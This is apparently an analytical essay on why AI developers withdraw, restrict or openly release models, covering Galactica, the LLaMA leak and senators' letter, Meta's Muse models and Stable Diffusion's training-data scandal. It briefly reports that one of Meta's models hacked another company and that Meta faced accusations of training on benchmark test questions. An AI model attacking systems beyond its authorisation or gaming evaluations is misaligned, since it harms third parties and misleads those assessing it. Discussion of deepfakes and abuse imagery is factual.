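ChatGPT may have been more accurate than Galactica, but there is little evidence for this. Pineau said Galactica invented things less often than other models because of its scientific training, and its scores on the truthfulness test are consistent with that. However, those scores compare it with OPT and BLOOM rather than ChatGPT, and the test involves picking answers from a list, which is different from producing a reference that exists. Disclaimers can't explain the difference either, because both systems had them.

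Ng thought Meta's reputation contributed to the backlash. Many people already distrusted the company over polarisation and disinformation on its social networks, and he expected that a less well-known or more trusted developer would have had more leeway. He considered this fair, since a company's record matters and large companies can push a new product on far more people. If he is right, a developer's existing reputation affects how much each new failure harms it. But distrust of Meta can't fully explain the withdrawal, because Meta had kept BlenderBot 3 online only three months earlier.

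The intended use probably mattered more. Meta offered Galactica to scientists for scientific work, where an invented reference defeats the purpose. Scientists are also unusually able and willing to check. Few people would have relied on BlenderBot 3 for a literature review. ChatGPT's users could ask for a poem or a politer email, where made-up facts did little harm. OpenAI had also used people's ratings of ChatGPT's answers to train it further to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. That made it harder, though far from impossible, to get the sort of output Greene had posted.

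OpenAI also had much more to lose by withdrawing than Meta did. Meta gave up a research demo, but within weeks OpenAI would have had to give up one of the fastest-growing services ever made, and the potential loss grew with every new user. Timing may also have mattered. Pineau said that the fabrications that shocked people in November 2022 would hardly have been news a year later.

Four cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, because the systems differed in several ways at once. But they make it hard to argue that the developer whose system makes the worst errors is the one that withdraws it.

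### How often withdrawal follows

A broader sample comes from Le Jeune and colleagues, who reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports on AI failures), social media and news sites. They kept the 68 that were failures of text chatbots, had caused or could cause harm to the organisation running the chatbot, and had credible evidence and a public record of at least a large part of the conversation.

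The main harm to the organisation was reputational damage in 87% of cases, legal liability in just over 10%, and financial loss in two cases. The organisation made no operational change in 69% of incidents, patched the system in 19%, and shut it down in 12%. If these last three percentages are shares of all 68 incidents, they come to 47, 13 and 8 incidents.

Even among failures embarrassing enough to enter the collection, about one in eight ended in a shutdown. The proportion among all chatbot failures is probably lower, because many never reach the news and organisations have less reason to act on a failure nobody has heard about. But some of the 69% may have made repairs without announcing them.

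The high share for reputation partly reflects how the authors chose their cases. They could include only published incidents, and publicity is what damages a reputation. They acknowledge this bias and warn against treating such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark. They also report that about a fifth of the reputational incidents had severe consequences, often including a shutdown. But a forced shutdown was itself enough for the top severity rating, so the ratings can't show that worse failures lead to more shutdowns.

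The figures also concern the deployer, the organisation that offers a chatbot to the public, which is often not the company that trained the model. The shutdowns include chatbots at DPD, a delivery company, and at a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California. When a car dealer switches off its chatbot, the developer can keep selling the underlying model to other customers. Only some of the eight or so shutdowns can therefore have been developers withdrawing their own systems.

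Everyone who wrote the study worked at Giskard, a company that sells AI testing. Giskard benefits if businesses believe that chatbot failures threaten their reputations and that existing safeguards miss most of them. The study supports both beliefs, and the commercial moderation services it tested caught only 10% to 50% of the harmful conversations. Giskard's interest may have affected what the study emphasises, although the company published the dataset, so others can check it. It is also less clear that Giskard benefits from the finding that most organisations changed nothing.

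A much larger study, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), covers all kinds of AI, including facial recognition and image generators. It draws on 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents, with one news article for each. A language model, GPT-5-mini, listed the responses that each article reported. It found none in 2,803 entries, some of which did not describe an AI incident, and a formatting error eliminated nine more. The model then sorted the remaining 6,893 entries by type of response, with up to five labels each.

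Between 19.5% and 25.2% of the classified entries, depending on the collection, reported some restriction of the system or its use. As a share of all 9,705 entries, the overall figure would be between about 14% and 18%. The study counts taking a model offline as a restriction, but also removing one feature, pausing use in one country, and OpenAI's decision to have ChatGPT remind users to take breaks. The share of incidents that ended in full withdrawal must therefore be smaller, though the study doesn't report it separately.

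Denial appeared in 3.3% to 4.4% of classified entries. This category covers organisations that publicly rejected responsibility or refused to act, and those reported to have stayed silent or delayed. Popchanovska and colleagues think the true share is higher, because journalists rarely write about a company that says nothing. An organisation can also deny fault while fixing the problem, so the low figure doesn't mean the rest accepted blame.

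Legal and regulatory action was more common than restriction, appearing in 33.5% to 44.6% of entries. News coverage probably inflates this share, since lawsuits are public and software fixes usually aren't. Months of public complaints about invented facts had not taken ChatGPT offline anywhere, but in one of the paper's examples, a regulator's order led OpenAI to block it in Italy. In 2023, after a data breach at OpenAI, the country's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI fixed several of the violations and restored the service that spring.

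Using a single article for each incident creates other errors. It was generally the first article, which would miss a withdrawal that happened a week later. The article could also report a withdrawal that didn't last. The technology site CNET told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to write articles, after readers found mistakes in them, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. In another case, an article about ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons also mentioned that Apple had suspended a different system, its news summaries, and the model recorded that suspension as a restriction in the ChatGPT case.

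Two people checked 300 of the classified entries, and the model's labels matched each person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other. This suggests the labels are usable in bulk, but they don't show that organisations did what they told the press. Some responses were only promises, and the study did not measure whether any response reduced harm.

Neither study can count the releases that developers held back for fear of an outcry, because an unreleased model produces no public incident. Concern for reputation could be preventing many bad releases, and these figures would look the same. The figures are more informative about the penalty a developer should expect if it does release a model. Someone at an AI company could reasonably conclude from them that a chatbot that embarrasses its maker will probably stay online.

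## The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

Three months after withdrawing the Galactica demo, Meta announced another language model, LLaMA, and this time made people apply for the weights. Within about a week, anyone could find a copy online. In June 2023, two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had let the weights leak. Six weeks later, Meta released the next version for almost anyone to download.

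### How the weights got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from about 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It said it would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks, so people could get similar results from much cheaper hardware.

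On 3 March someone shared the weights over BitTorrent, which lets users copy files directly from one another, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta didn't deny the leak. A spokesperson said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that Meta still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

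Meta also tried to get copies removed. On 6 March it sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, which complied. Two weeks later it asked GitHub to remove a script that downloaded LLaMA from another site, and GitHub did so the next day. These requests made the weights a little harder to find, but BitTorrent has no central host that could delete them.

Programmers were already building on LLaMA. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running the models on a user's own computer. Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest version to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. They reported that it had cost little to make and that its abilities were comparable to those of one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. They put a demo online but soon took it down. The senators later attributed the removal to Alpaca's incorrect and troubling answers, although the Gizmodo headline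 they cited also mentioned rising costs. As with Galactica, the technology remained available after the demo came down, because Stanford had released the training recipe and anyone with the LLaMA weights could follow it.

### What the senators wrote

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023. Blumenthal chaired the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its senior minority member. They had held a hearing on AI the month before, with OpenAI's Sam Altman among the witnesses.

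The senators conceded several points to Meta. They wrote that open models let a larger community find and fix vulnerabilities, and that researchers can do things with a full model that they can't easily do with a closed one such as GPT-4. They also worried that competition would suffer if a few companies held all the expertise. But they pointed out that a developer can update and control a centralised model when people abuse it. Their example of an abused open model was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people had used to make pornographic fakes of real women.

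The senators' main charge was that Meta should have seen the leak coming. They called the spread of the weights regrettable but predictable, since Meta had handed out the full model with apparently minimal protection. That charge seems fair, and Solaiman's work on forms of release also treats gating as unreliable once people can download the weights. The senators also put "leak" in quotation marks and noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success, hinting that Meta didn't much mind. This is harder to support because Meta did try to get copies removed, though sending takedown requests takes a large company little effort.

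The senators also wrote that Meta appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the model's risks. They inferred this from the short documents Meta had published with the model, which covered technical measurements of bias but little else about abuse. The inference wasn't conclusive, because Meta could have assessed the risks without publishing the results. In their first question, the senators asked Meta what assessments it had made.

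The senators warned of spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment, obscene material involving children, and answers about self-harm. They didn't mention biological weapons, attacks on vital systems or any other catastrophe. Three months after the leak, they offered little evidence even for the smaller harms. The actual uses of LLaMA they cited were Alpaca and some people's attempts to automate their conversations on the dating app Tinder. They wrote that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting the model.

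The senators also compared how LLaMA and ChatGPT responded to a request for a note pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money. ChatGPT refused, while LLaMA wrote the note. The comparison is somewhat uneven because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for public use, whereas LLaMA was a base model that nobody had trained to refuse anything, although the leak had made it available to the public too.

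The letter ended with nine questions for Meta to answer by 15 June. The main ones were these:

- What risk assessment did Meta make before release, how many researchers did it approve, and how did it vet them?
- What had it done since the leak to limit the damage and track misuse?
- What had it done in training to stop the model from helping with fraud, self-harm and cybercrime?
- Had it considered hosted access instead of giving researchers the weights?
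- Did it have any policy on when a model should not be public, for example because of its size or its skill at particular tasks?
- Could it publish its approach to risk in a document like the one OpenAI had released for GPT-4?

In the last two of their nine questions, the senators asked whether Meta trained its models on the personal data of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp users. These questions had little to do with the leak, which suggests that Meta's record on privacy influenced the scrutiny it received.

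### What stood behind the letter

Hawley's office titled its press release *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), but the letter was a request. The senators didn't mention a subpoena, which Senate committees can use to compel a company to hand over documents. They reminded Zuckerberg that Congress was considering legislation and that Meta was already under a consent decree, a binding settlement, with the Federal Trade Commission. So by refusing to answer, Meta would mainly have lost political goodwill, which a company facing new laws has some reason to value.

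If Meta replied, it doesn't seem to have published its answers. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but at a company meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to "an open science-based approach to AI research". Without published answers, outsiders couldn't learn how many people Meta had approved or whether it had assessed the risk of a leak, so the senators' questions did little to inform others who might have punished Meta.

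Several people told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open research. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the letter a "nasty gram". He said it carried an implied "or else", though the senators weren't openly threatening to regulate. He expected lawmakers to next pressure companies that host open models or do business with them, and so regulate open-source AI without passing a law.

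Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building open models on a reproduction of LLaMA's training data, disputed the harms. He had helped create a widely used anti-spam system and said spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages. He also pointed out that people write malicious programs in ordinary programming languages, which nobody restricts. His point about bulk spam is plausible, but it doesn't cover fraud aimed at one person, where a convincing personal message is more useful. Others suspected that OpenAI or Microsoft was behind the letter but offered no evidence.

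Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI lab, accepted that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam. He still thought the release was an acceptable risk because the models were smaller and less capable than the best closed ones. A research institute in the United Arab Emirates had just released a better model than LLaMA, so he doubted that withholding LLaMA would have slowed the spread of the technology much. He said it was often better to regulate what people do with a technology than who can have it.

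Thierer's objection is the most serious of these, because a letter from two senators can frighten a company without meeting any standard of proof. But Blumenthal and Hawley proposed no restriction and acknowledged most of the benefits their critics mentioned. The letter also did not stop Meta from releasing its next model openly. It could still have frightened smaller groups without Meta's lawyers, although none of the critics gave an example.

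### Why Meta opened Llama 2

On 18 July 2023 Meta and Microsoft announced Llama 2, a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Meta now allowed many commercial uses and no longer limited the weights to approved researchers. The licence came with a policy forbidding certain uses, so the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, disputes Meta's use of the term.

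The simplest reading is that the pressure failed. The senators had complained that a sophisticated model was available to anyone and had asked about hosted access as an alternative. Meta then deliberately made a better model available to anyone, though it may not have been responding to the senators.

A more generous reading is that the pressure changed how Meta released Llama 2. The new model differed from LLaMA in ways that matched several of the senators' complaints. When collecting training data, Meta excluded websites that often disclose personal information. It also released chat versions alongside the base models. Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons between pairs of answers to build two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and trained the chat versions to score well on both. It published a detailed account of this work.

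The senators' letter probably had little effect on Meta's safety work, because Meta could hardly have planned the data filtering, collected more than a million human judgements and trained the models in the six weeks between the letter and the release. The March leak and the reaction to Galactica may have had some influence. Meta also had a commercial reason, since businesses want a chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't insult their customers. Meta released the base models too, so anyone who disliked the safety training could download a version without it.

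The third reading is that the leak helped Meta by winning over developers. By the time of the letter, people outside the company had written software for running LLaMA at home, and Together had set out to reproduce its training data. Llama.cpp later became the core of many tools for running language models on personal computers. This work made Meta's models more useful at no cost to Meta. Some of it would probably have happened without the leak, because researchers could apply for LLaMA legitimately and the Llama 2 licence would have attracted programmers anyway.

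The leak may have mattered more as an accidental trial of open release. Before March 2023, Meta could only guess what would happen if anyone could download one of its best language models. It then had four months to watch the reaction before it released Llama 2. Critics wrote articles, two senators sent a letter, and many developers were delighted. The reputational penalty (L in the earlier condition for holding back) turned out to be small, and the gain from releasing (G) looked larger than before. This is an inference from the timing, but it explains the decision to open Llama 2 better than the letter does. If it is correct, the weak backlash made the next release easier.

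### Meta's policy from Llama 3.1 to Muse

After Llama 2, Meta kept releasing weights openly for almost two years, then stopped, and then partly resumed.

| Date | Model | Who could download the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers, until the leak |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone, under a licence with some restrictions |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | The same, in sizes up to 405 billion parameters |
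| April 2025 | Llama 4 | The same, but Meta never released the largest version |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Nobody outside Meta |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone, with limits on commercial use |

The largest Llama 3.1 model was about six times the size of the largest LLaMA. In a 2024 blog post, quoted by Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" because it spreads benefits and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies. According to Fortune, he acknowledged in a 2024 podcast that it might not be safe to open a model after a significant change in capabilities. Meta had both commercial and reputational reasons to favour openness at this stage. Giving the models away brought it influence over what other companies built, and it wanted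 to please the developers who used them.

The backlash against Llama 4 was over complaints that Meta had exaggerated how good it was. Meta's announcement cited a high score on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the models people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. Some critics also accused Meta of training on the test questions, which it denied. A developer can answer this sort of criticism by building a stronger model. To do so, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang to run its AI work.

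The following month Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (*Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, 2025). This was consistent with what he had said on the podcast. It also suited a company that had just made a very expensive investment and might want to sell access to the results.

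Muse Spark, the new team's first model, was available only through Meta when it came out in April 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says that before safeguards the model had probably reached the company's "high risk" category for chemical and biological capabilities. Wang later gave this as a reason for keeping it closed, telling Bloomberg that early training had triggered some high-risk areas, "particularly around bio risk", according to telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*.

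If Wang's account is right, Meta held back the weights of a working model because of the risk of a catastrophe. But it relied on its own tests, which outsiders couldn't have known about beforehand, so it was not responding to public anger. Safety may not have been its only reason. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published two days before the launch, reported that Meta planned to open versions of its new models eventually, but wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and to check first that the models added no new level of risk.

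Meta's decision to withhold Muse Spark's weights also hurt the company's reputation. Many developers had built projects on Llama, and the article *Life After Llama* reports that the closed release worried them. These developers had the most immediate interest of anyone outside Meta in its release policy, and they wanted the weights, so their pressure gave Meta a reason to release more.

In August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model for personal computers, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2. It did so days after one of its models had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay point out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked what made Meta think anyone could control something far more capable. Matt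 Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future supported open-source AI but thought only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems. Meta would probably have waited longer after the hack if fear of backlash governed its decisions.

Commercial and political motives explain the August decision better. Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta was trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and to reassure investors. Chinese developers were releasing strong open models, so offering an American alternative also gave Meta a case for support from Washington. Zuckerberg told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about any specific risk others were discussing. He also argued that delaying American releases "even by a month" could endanger the country's lead. So Meta cared about its standing with politicians,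 but expected releasing models to improve it.

Meta did not go back to releasing the weights of all its models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the company launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would release the weights. She noted that the European Union's AI Act has an exemption for open-source models that does not cover the most advanced ones. Opening its best models would therefore not have exempted Meta from the Act's heavier duties.

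Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be open, and that the model met Meta's internal thresholds for release. Meta published detailed results with the weights and promised a full evaluation report "soon", so it released the weights, which it can't recall, before publishing the complete evidence. The announcement doesn't mention testing versions with the safeguards deliberately removed, which OpenAI had done for its gpt-oss models. It advertises that the model, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two desktop computers. These are expensive, but a small organisation could buy them, so the model's size offers less protection than it once would have.

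Three days earlier, Meta had launched Muse Wonder, a more capable model, without releasing its weights. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta acknowledged the open model is the weaker of the two. Keeping the best model and giving away the next best makes commercial sense, since Meta can sell the stronger model and attract developers with the weaker one. It is also cautious if the strongest models are the most dangerous, so it is unclear from the choice alone whether commercial interest or caution mattered more.

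The safety thresholds are the clearest change since 2023, when the senators asked whether Meta had any policy on which models should not be public. Meta now has one, but most of its main competitors adopted similar policies in the meantime, and the biological risks that worried Meta in 2026 were not among the harms in the senators' letter.

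## Stable Diffusion and users' resistance to restrictions

Six months before LLaMA leaked, the London start-up Stability AI deliberately let anyone download Stable Diffusion, a powerful image generator. A member of Congress objected within weeks, and Stability AI then made the next major version harder to misuse. Many users disliked the changes, and those who preferred the old version kept using it.

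### What Stability AI gave away

In April 2022 OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which turns a written description into a picture, and offered it only through its own website. In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, the MIT researchers Casper, Christoffersen and Yew list ten precautions that OpenAI took, such as removing offensive material from the training data and having outsiders look for problems. They knew of no clear case in which someone had got the system to produce particularly offensive pictures.

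Stability AI released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. The programmer Simon Willison said it was similar to DALL-E with one crucial difference: "they released the whole thing" (Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). The model was a single file of a few gigabytes and needed about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it could run on a good gaming computer.

| | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
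| --- | --- | --- |
| Where it ran | OpenAI's servers | The user's own computer, or a website |
| How people got it | They signed up, gave a reason and, until September 2022, waited | They downloaded it |
| Forbidden requests | OpenAI blocked explicit words and famous names | The downloaded model accepted any request |
| Forbidden pictures | OpenAI's filter removed them | A filter removed some, unless the user switched it off |
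| Repeated abuse | OpenAI could ban the user | The licence forbade it, but there was no account to close |

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the filter as removing pictures the user might not want and explains that users could readily adjust it, so it was never meant to restrain a determined user. The announcement also states that users were responsible for ethical and legal use.

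Stability AI first gave Stable Diffusion's weights to researchers, and the weights leaked before the public release, as LLaMA's later did. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, people on 4chan used the leaked model to make pornographic fakes of celebrities. Reddit later used its rules against intimate images made without consent to ban several forums devoted to AI pornography. Private individuals were also at risk, because someone with three to five photographs of a person could train the model to depict that person.

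Casper and colleagues partly blame OpenAI, arguing that it made copies easier to fund and build by publishing DALL-E 2's methods and showing that such a system could work. They add that OpenAI's long report on the model's risks barely considered this. Stable Diffusion, a comparable open model, followed in less than five months. The label "copycat" is a little unfair to it, since it grew out of research that a German university group and a New York company, Runway, had published in 2021. But the speed of its release suggests that a careful developer can delay misuse only until a less careful one catches up.

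### Eshoo's letter and the charge of moral panic

In September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic representative from California, wrote to the president's national security adviser and the head of the White House science office about the release of Stable Diffusion. Her letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, called the release unsafe and asked them to use any powers they had against it and similar releases.

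Eshoo had some direct evidence of misuse. People had used the model to make pictures of violently beaten Asian women and posted them in chat rooms, and there were reports of 4chan threads full of pornography, some of it showing real people. She also quoted a Discord message in which Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive, told users who wanted to make sexual or offensive pictures to "make it on your own GPUs when the model is released" and listed graphics processors that would work. Mostaque may mainly have wanted to keep such pictures off his company's servers, but the message makes it hard to argue that Stability AI hadn't foreseen this use.

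Her most serious claim, that people were already making sexual images of real children on their own computers, was an inference she thought "plausible and probable." She wrote that nobody could know how many because the model was open, and Stability AI indeed could not see what people did with downloaded copies.

Eshoo suggested export controls, the US rules that limit transfers of goods and technical information with both civilian and dangerous uses. She compared AI models to nuclear materials, which can produce electricity or "horrible atrocities". The comparison may suit some later models better than it suits an image generator. Export controls were a poor way to deal with this release because the company was in London, part of the research team was in Munich, and Mostaque had already said that developers in Russia had replicated the model. At best, controls might have affected the next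 release by an American company.

She also accused Stability AI of having a financial motive. Citing press reports, she wrote that the company had released the model soon after training it and was in talks to raise capital, and she argued that developers should not profit from carelessness. On 17 October, less than a month after she made the letter public, Stability AI raised $101 million, according to Tokenized HQ's *Are you looking for a timeline of all Stable Diffusion release dates?*. The talks had begun before the letter, so investors may have already decided. But a public complaint from a member of Congress evidently didn't deter them, and the release had made a little-known company famous.

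Ryan Khurana replied to Eshoo in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022). He worked for WOMBO.ai, a company that sold generative AI, so he had a commercial interest in the outcome. He pointed out that every general-purpose tool has bad uses, and that few people want gatekeepers for the internet because some websites are malicious. In his view, the law should punish someone who uses a tool illegally, and its maker only if the maker intended the harm. He also noted that the US Constitution protects much offensive and pornographic speech, and that the same technology could help detect illegal images.

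Khurana was right that the model had many legitimate uses. Within two months, people had built numerous products on it and had recreated, at far lower cost, much of what DALL-E 2 could do. His proposal to punish only the user is weaker, because it depends on finding someone who may have worked anonymously on a home computer, and it comes too late to protect the person depicted. He compared Stable Diffusion to Photoshop, which people had long used to fake photographs. But Photoshop takes time and skill, and Casper and colleagues compared it to a musket and Stable Diffusion to an assault rifle.

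### Mostaque's case for openness

Mostaque's main argument was that control of AI should not be up to "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto", as he told the columnist Parmy Olson, whose article appeared in the Taipei Times. He said he worried more about whether the public would have access to AI than about the harm his software might do.

He thought fake images would spread whatever Stability AI did, and that people would adjust by no longer treating a picture as proof. He expected 99% of users to have good intentions, but if a million people used the model, that would still leave 10,000 who didn't. Public scepticism helps much more with political fakes than with sexual ones, since a picture can humiliate a woman even when everyone knows it is fake.

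Mostaque made a fuller case for open models in May 2023 in a submission to Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, a few weeks before they wrote to Meta about LLaMA. Stability AI (2023) argued that researchers can examine an open model for flaws but may have to trust the developer of a closed one. It also said that a bank or public agency can adapt an open model without sending confidential data to another company, that small businesses can build on one without paying to train their own, and that a country with open models depends less on a few suppliers. The company compared open models to Linux, the open operating system that runs many of the world's servers.

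Stability AI also objected to treating the model's developer as the only gatekeeper. Other companies gather the data, rent out the computers, build the applications and spread the results, and each can do something to prevent harm. Its written evidence to a House committee the same month, *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), put more of the responsibility on the user, who "ultimately determines the content and usage of any generated material".

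The investigation of Stable Diffusion's training data later showed that the argument about scrutiny was partly right. The argument about shared responsibility has a practical weakness, because if six kinds of company can each prevent some of the harm, each can also say that another should have done it. Stability AI and Runway had already argued the previous autumn over who was allowed to release the model.

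### Who decided to release version 1.5

In October 2022, Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face. Stability AI called the release a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to take the model down. A Hugging Face employee then opened a public discussion and asked both companies to explain themselves there (julien-c, in *Legal issue(s)*).

Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach. He said researchers from Runway and the university in Munich had created the model, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power to retrain it. Stability AI soon withdrew its request. One user said the licence on earlier versions gave everyone an irrevocable right to distribute models derived from them. If so, Stability AI had already given up the right to stop the release.

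Stability AI had been promising version 1.5 for weeks. Daniel Jeffries, then its chief information officer, wrote in a blog post at the time that the company was holding it back because regulators and the public wanted it to do more to prevent illegal uses. Users in the Hugging Face discussion blamed Eshoo by name, and one said she had lost their vote. Her letter criticising Stability AI seems to have helped delay the company's release, but it didn't delay the model's availability because another organisation had a copy and released it.

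When several groups make a model together and each has the weights, the public gets them as soon as the least cautious group decides to publish. Pressure on the best-known partner may only let a lesser-known one take the credit, as some users accused Runway of doing.

Most people in the discussion sided with Runway. They wanted the model Stability AI had promised, and several called the company's hesitation censorship. A few worried that the release would provoke Congress into restricting open-source AI altogether. One perceptive user predicted that fewer people would upgrade if Stability AI built restrictions into later versions.

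### Version 2.0 and the users who objected

Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for version 2.0, which it released in November 2022. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes Mostaque telling users that an open model can't safely contain both children and sexual content: "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW." (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual.) A model that has learned about both can combine them, and users can switch off any filter. Leaving dangerous material out before training is the kind of defence that has held up best on open-weight models.

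The new version was also worse at imitating particular artists. Users had often added "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a game artist who had publicly criticised such copying, but this no longer worked. Mostaque said that nobody had removed artists from the data. Stability AI had replaced OpenAI's component for connecting words with pictures with one trained on different data, which contained fewer artists and celebrities. Meyer (2022) reports in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that Mostaque was less willing to discuss whether fear of lawsuits had played a part, and thinks it reasonable to assume that it had. By the following spring, Stability AI was taking the anger seriously enough to tell the House committee that it would let artists opt out of training for upcoming versions.

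Users accused the company of censorship. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models with no restrictions, and one of its moderators argued that an artist's brush can draw whatever the artist wants. Mostaque answered that people could train sexual content back into the model themselves, and that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model trained on both sexual images and images of children. His second answer was good, but the first weakened it somewhat, because someone who wanted to make abuse images could also retrain the model, though that would take time and skill.

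Version 2.1 came out about two weeks later. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), it had more data, more training and "less restrictive dataset filtering". The change was partly a retreat under pressure from users, but the company also had a technical reason. The first filter had wrongly removed many ordinary pictures of people, which left the model bad at drawing them. The new filter still removed adult content.

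Eshoo and the artists pressed Stability AI for more restrictions, while users, on whom its popularity depended, pressed for fewer. Users could easily refuse the restrictions by keeping version 1.5 and everything they had built on it.

### Child abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on part of LAION-5B, an index of links to billions of online images with their captions, which a German non-profit had published for anyone to use. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023), of the Stanford Internet Observatory, checked LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. He compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse images, searched for pictures similar to the matches, and used automatic classifiers to find new candidates. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models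 Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view the abuse images themselves, and that a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could.

They found more than 3,200 suspected images, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023), and outside checks confirmed about a third. Until then, researchers had thought that image generators produced abuse images only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photographs of children. The finding meant that some models had also learned from real abuse. It's harder to say how much this affected what the models could produce. The suspected images made up less than one in a million of the images in the index, and a model trained without them could still have combined adult pornography with harmless photographs of children, as Mostaque had warned.

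Thiel could make this discovery because the index was public. Outsiders could not have checked DALL-E 2's training data in the same way, so the discovery is good evidence for Mostaque's claim that openness lets people find problems. But finding the problem did not let anyone correct the copies of Stable Diffusion that people already had.

LAION responded by immediately taking the index offline. It published a cleaned version in August 2024, after removing more than 2,000 links with help from the Stanford group and child-protection organisations. Models trained on the old data stayed available for longer. The Decoder reports that Thiel's study called for an end to the distribution of models based on version 1.5, yet Runway's official page for it stayed up for another eight months.

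Stability AI responded to the study by distancing itself from that version. In a press report preserved by the AI Incident Database, a spokesman pointed out that Runway had released version 1.5 and added that Stability AI's own later versions had filtered out more explicit material. Three months later, Stability AI's *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) also attributed version 1.0 to the Munich group, and dated the company's sole control of development to version 2.0. The company was right about who had published which files, but in August 2022 it had announced the first public release as its own and enjoyed the attention. In the 2024 comments, the company also claimed that Stable Diffusion models were behind up to 80% of all AI-generated images.

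In the earlier condition for holding back, *a* was the chance that people would establish a model's part in a harm. Here people knew which model was involved, but each company could still blame another. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes version 1.5 as Runway's creation, with funding from Stability AI. Readers who wanted to punish someone could target at least two companies, a university, or the websites hosting the file.

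Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, calling this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. But David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company days earlier why the model was still available, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. French authorities had also just charged the founder of the messaging app Telegram, partly over abuse images on the app, and Harris said this showed that founders could be held personally responsible. If outside pressure did cause the removal, Runway may have feared prosecution more than bad publicity.

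Other people quickly uploaded the file again. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* is the page for one copy, and it links to another that it describes as identical to Runway's original, for people who still need the model to test older software. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* belongs to a third copy, which its owner labels a mirror of the deleted page. The uploaders may have had innocent reasons, but because of their copies, the removal did little to stop anyone who knew the model's name from getting it.

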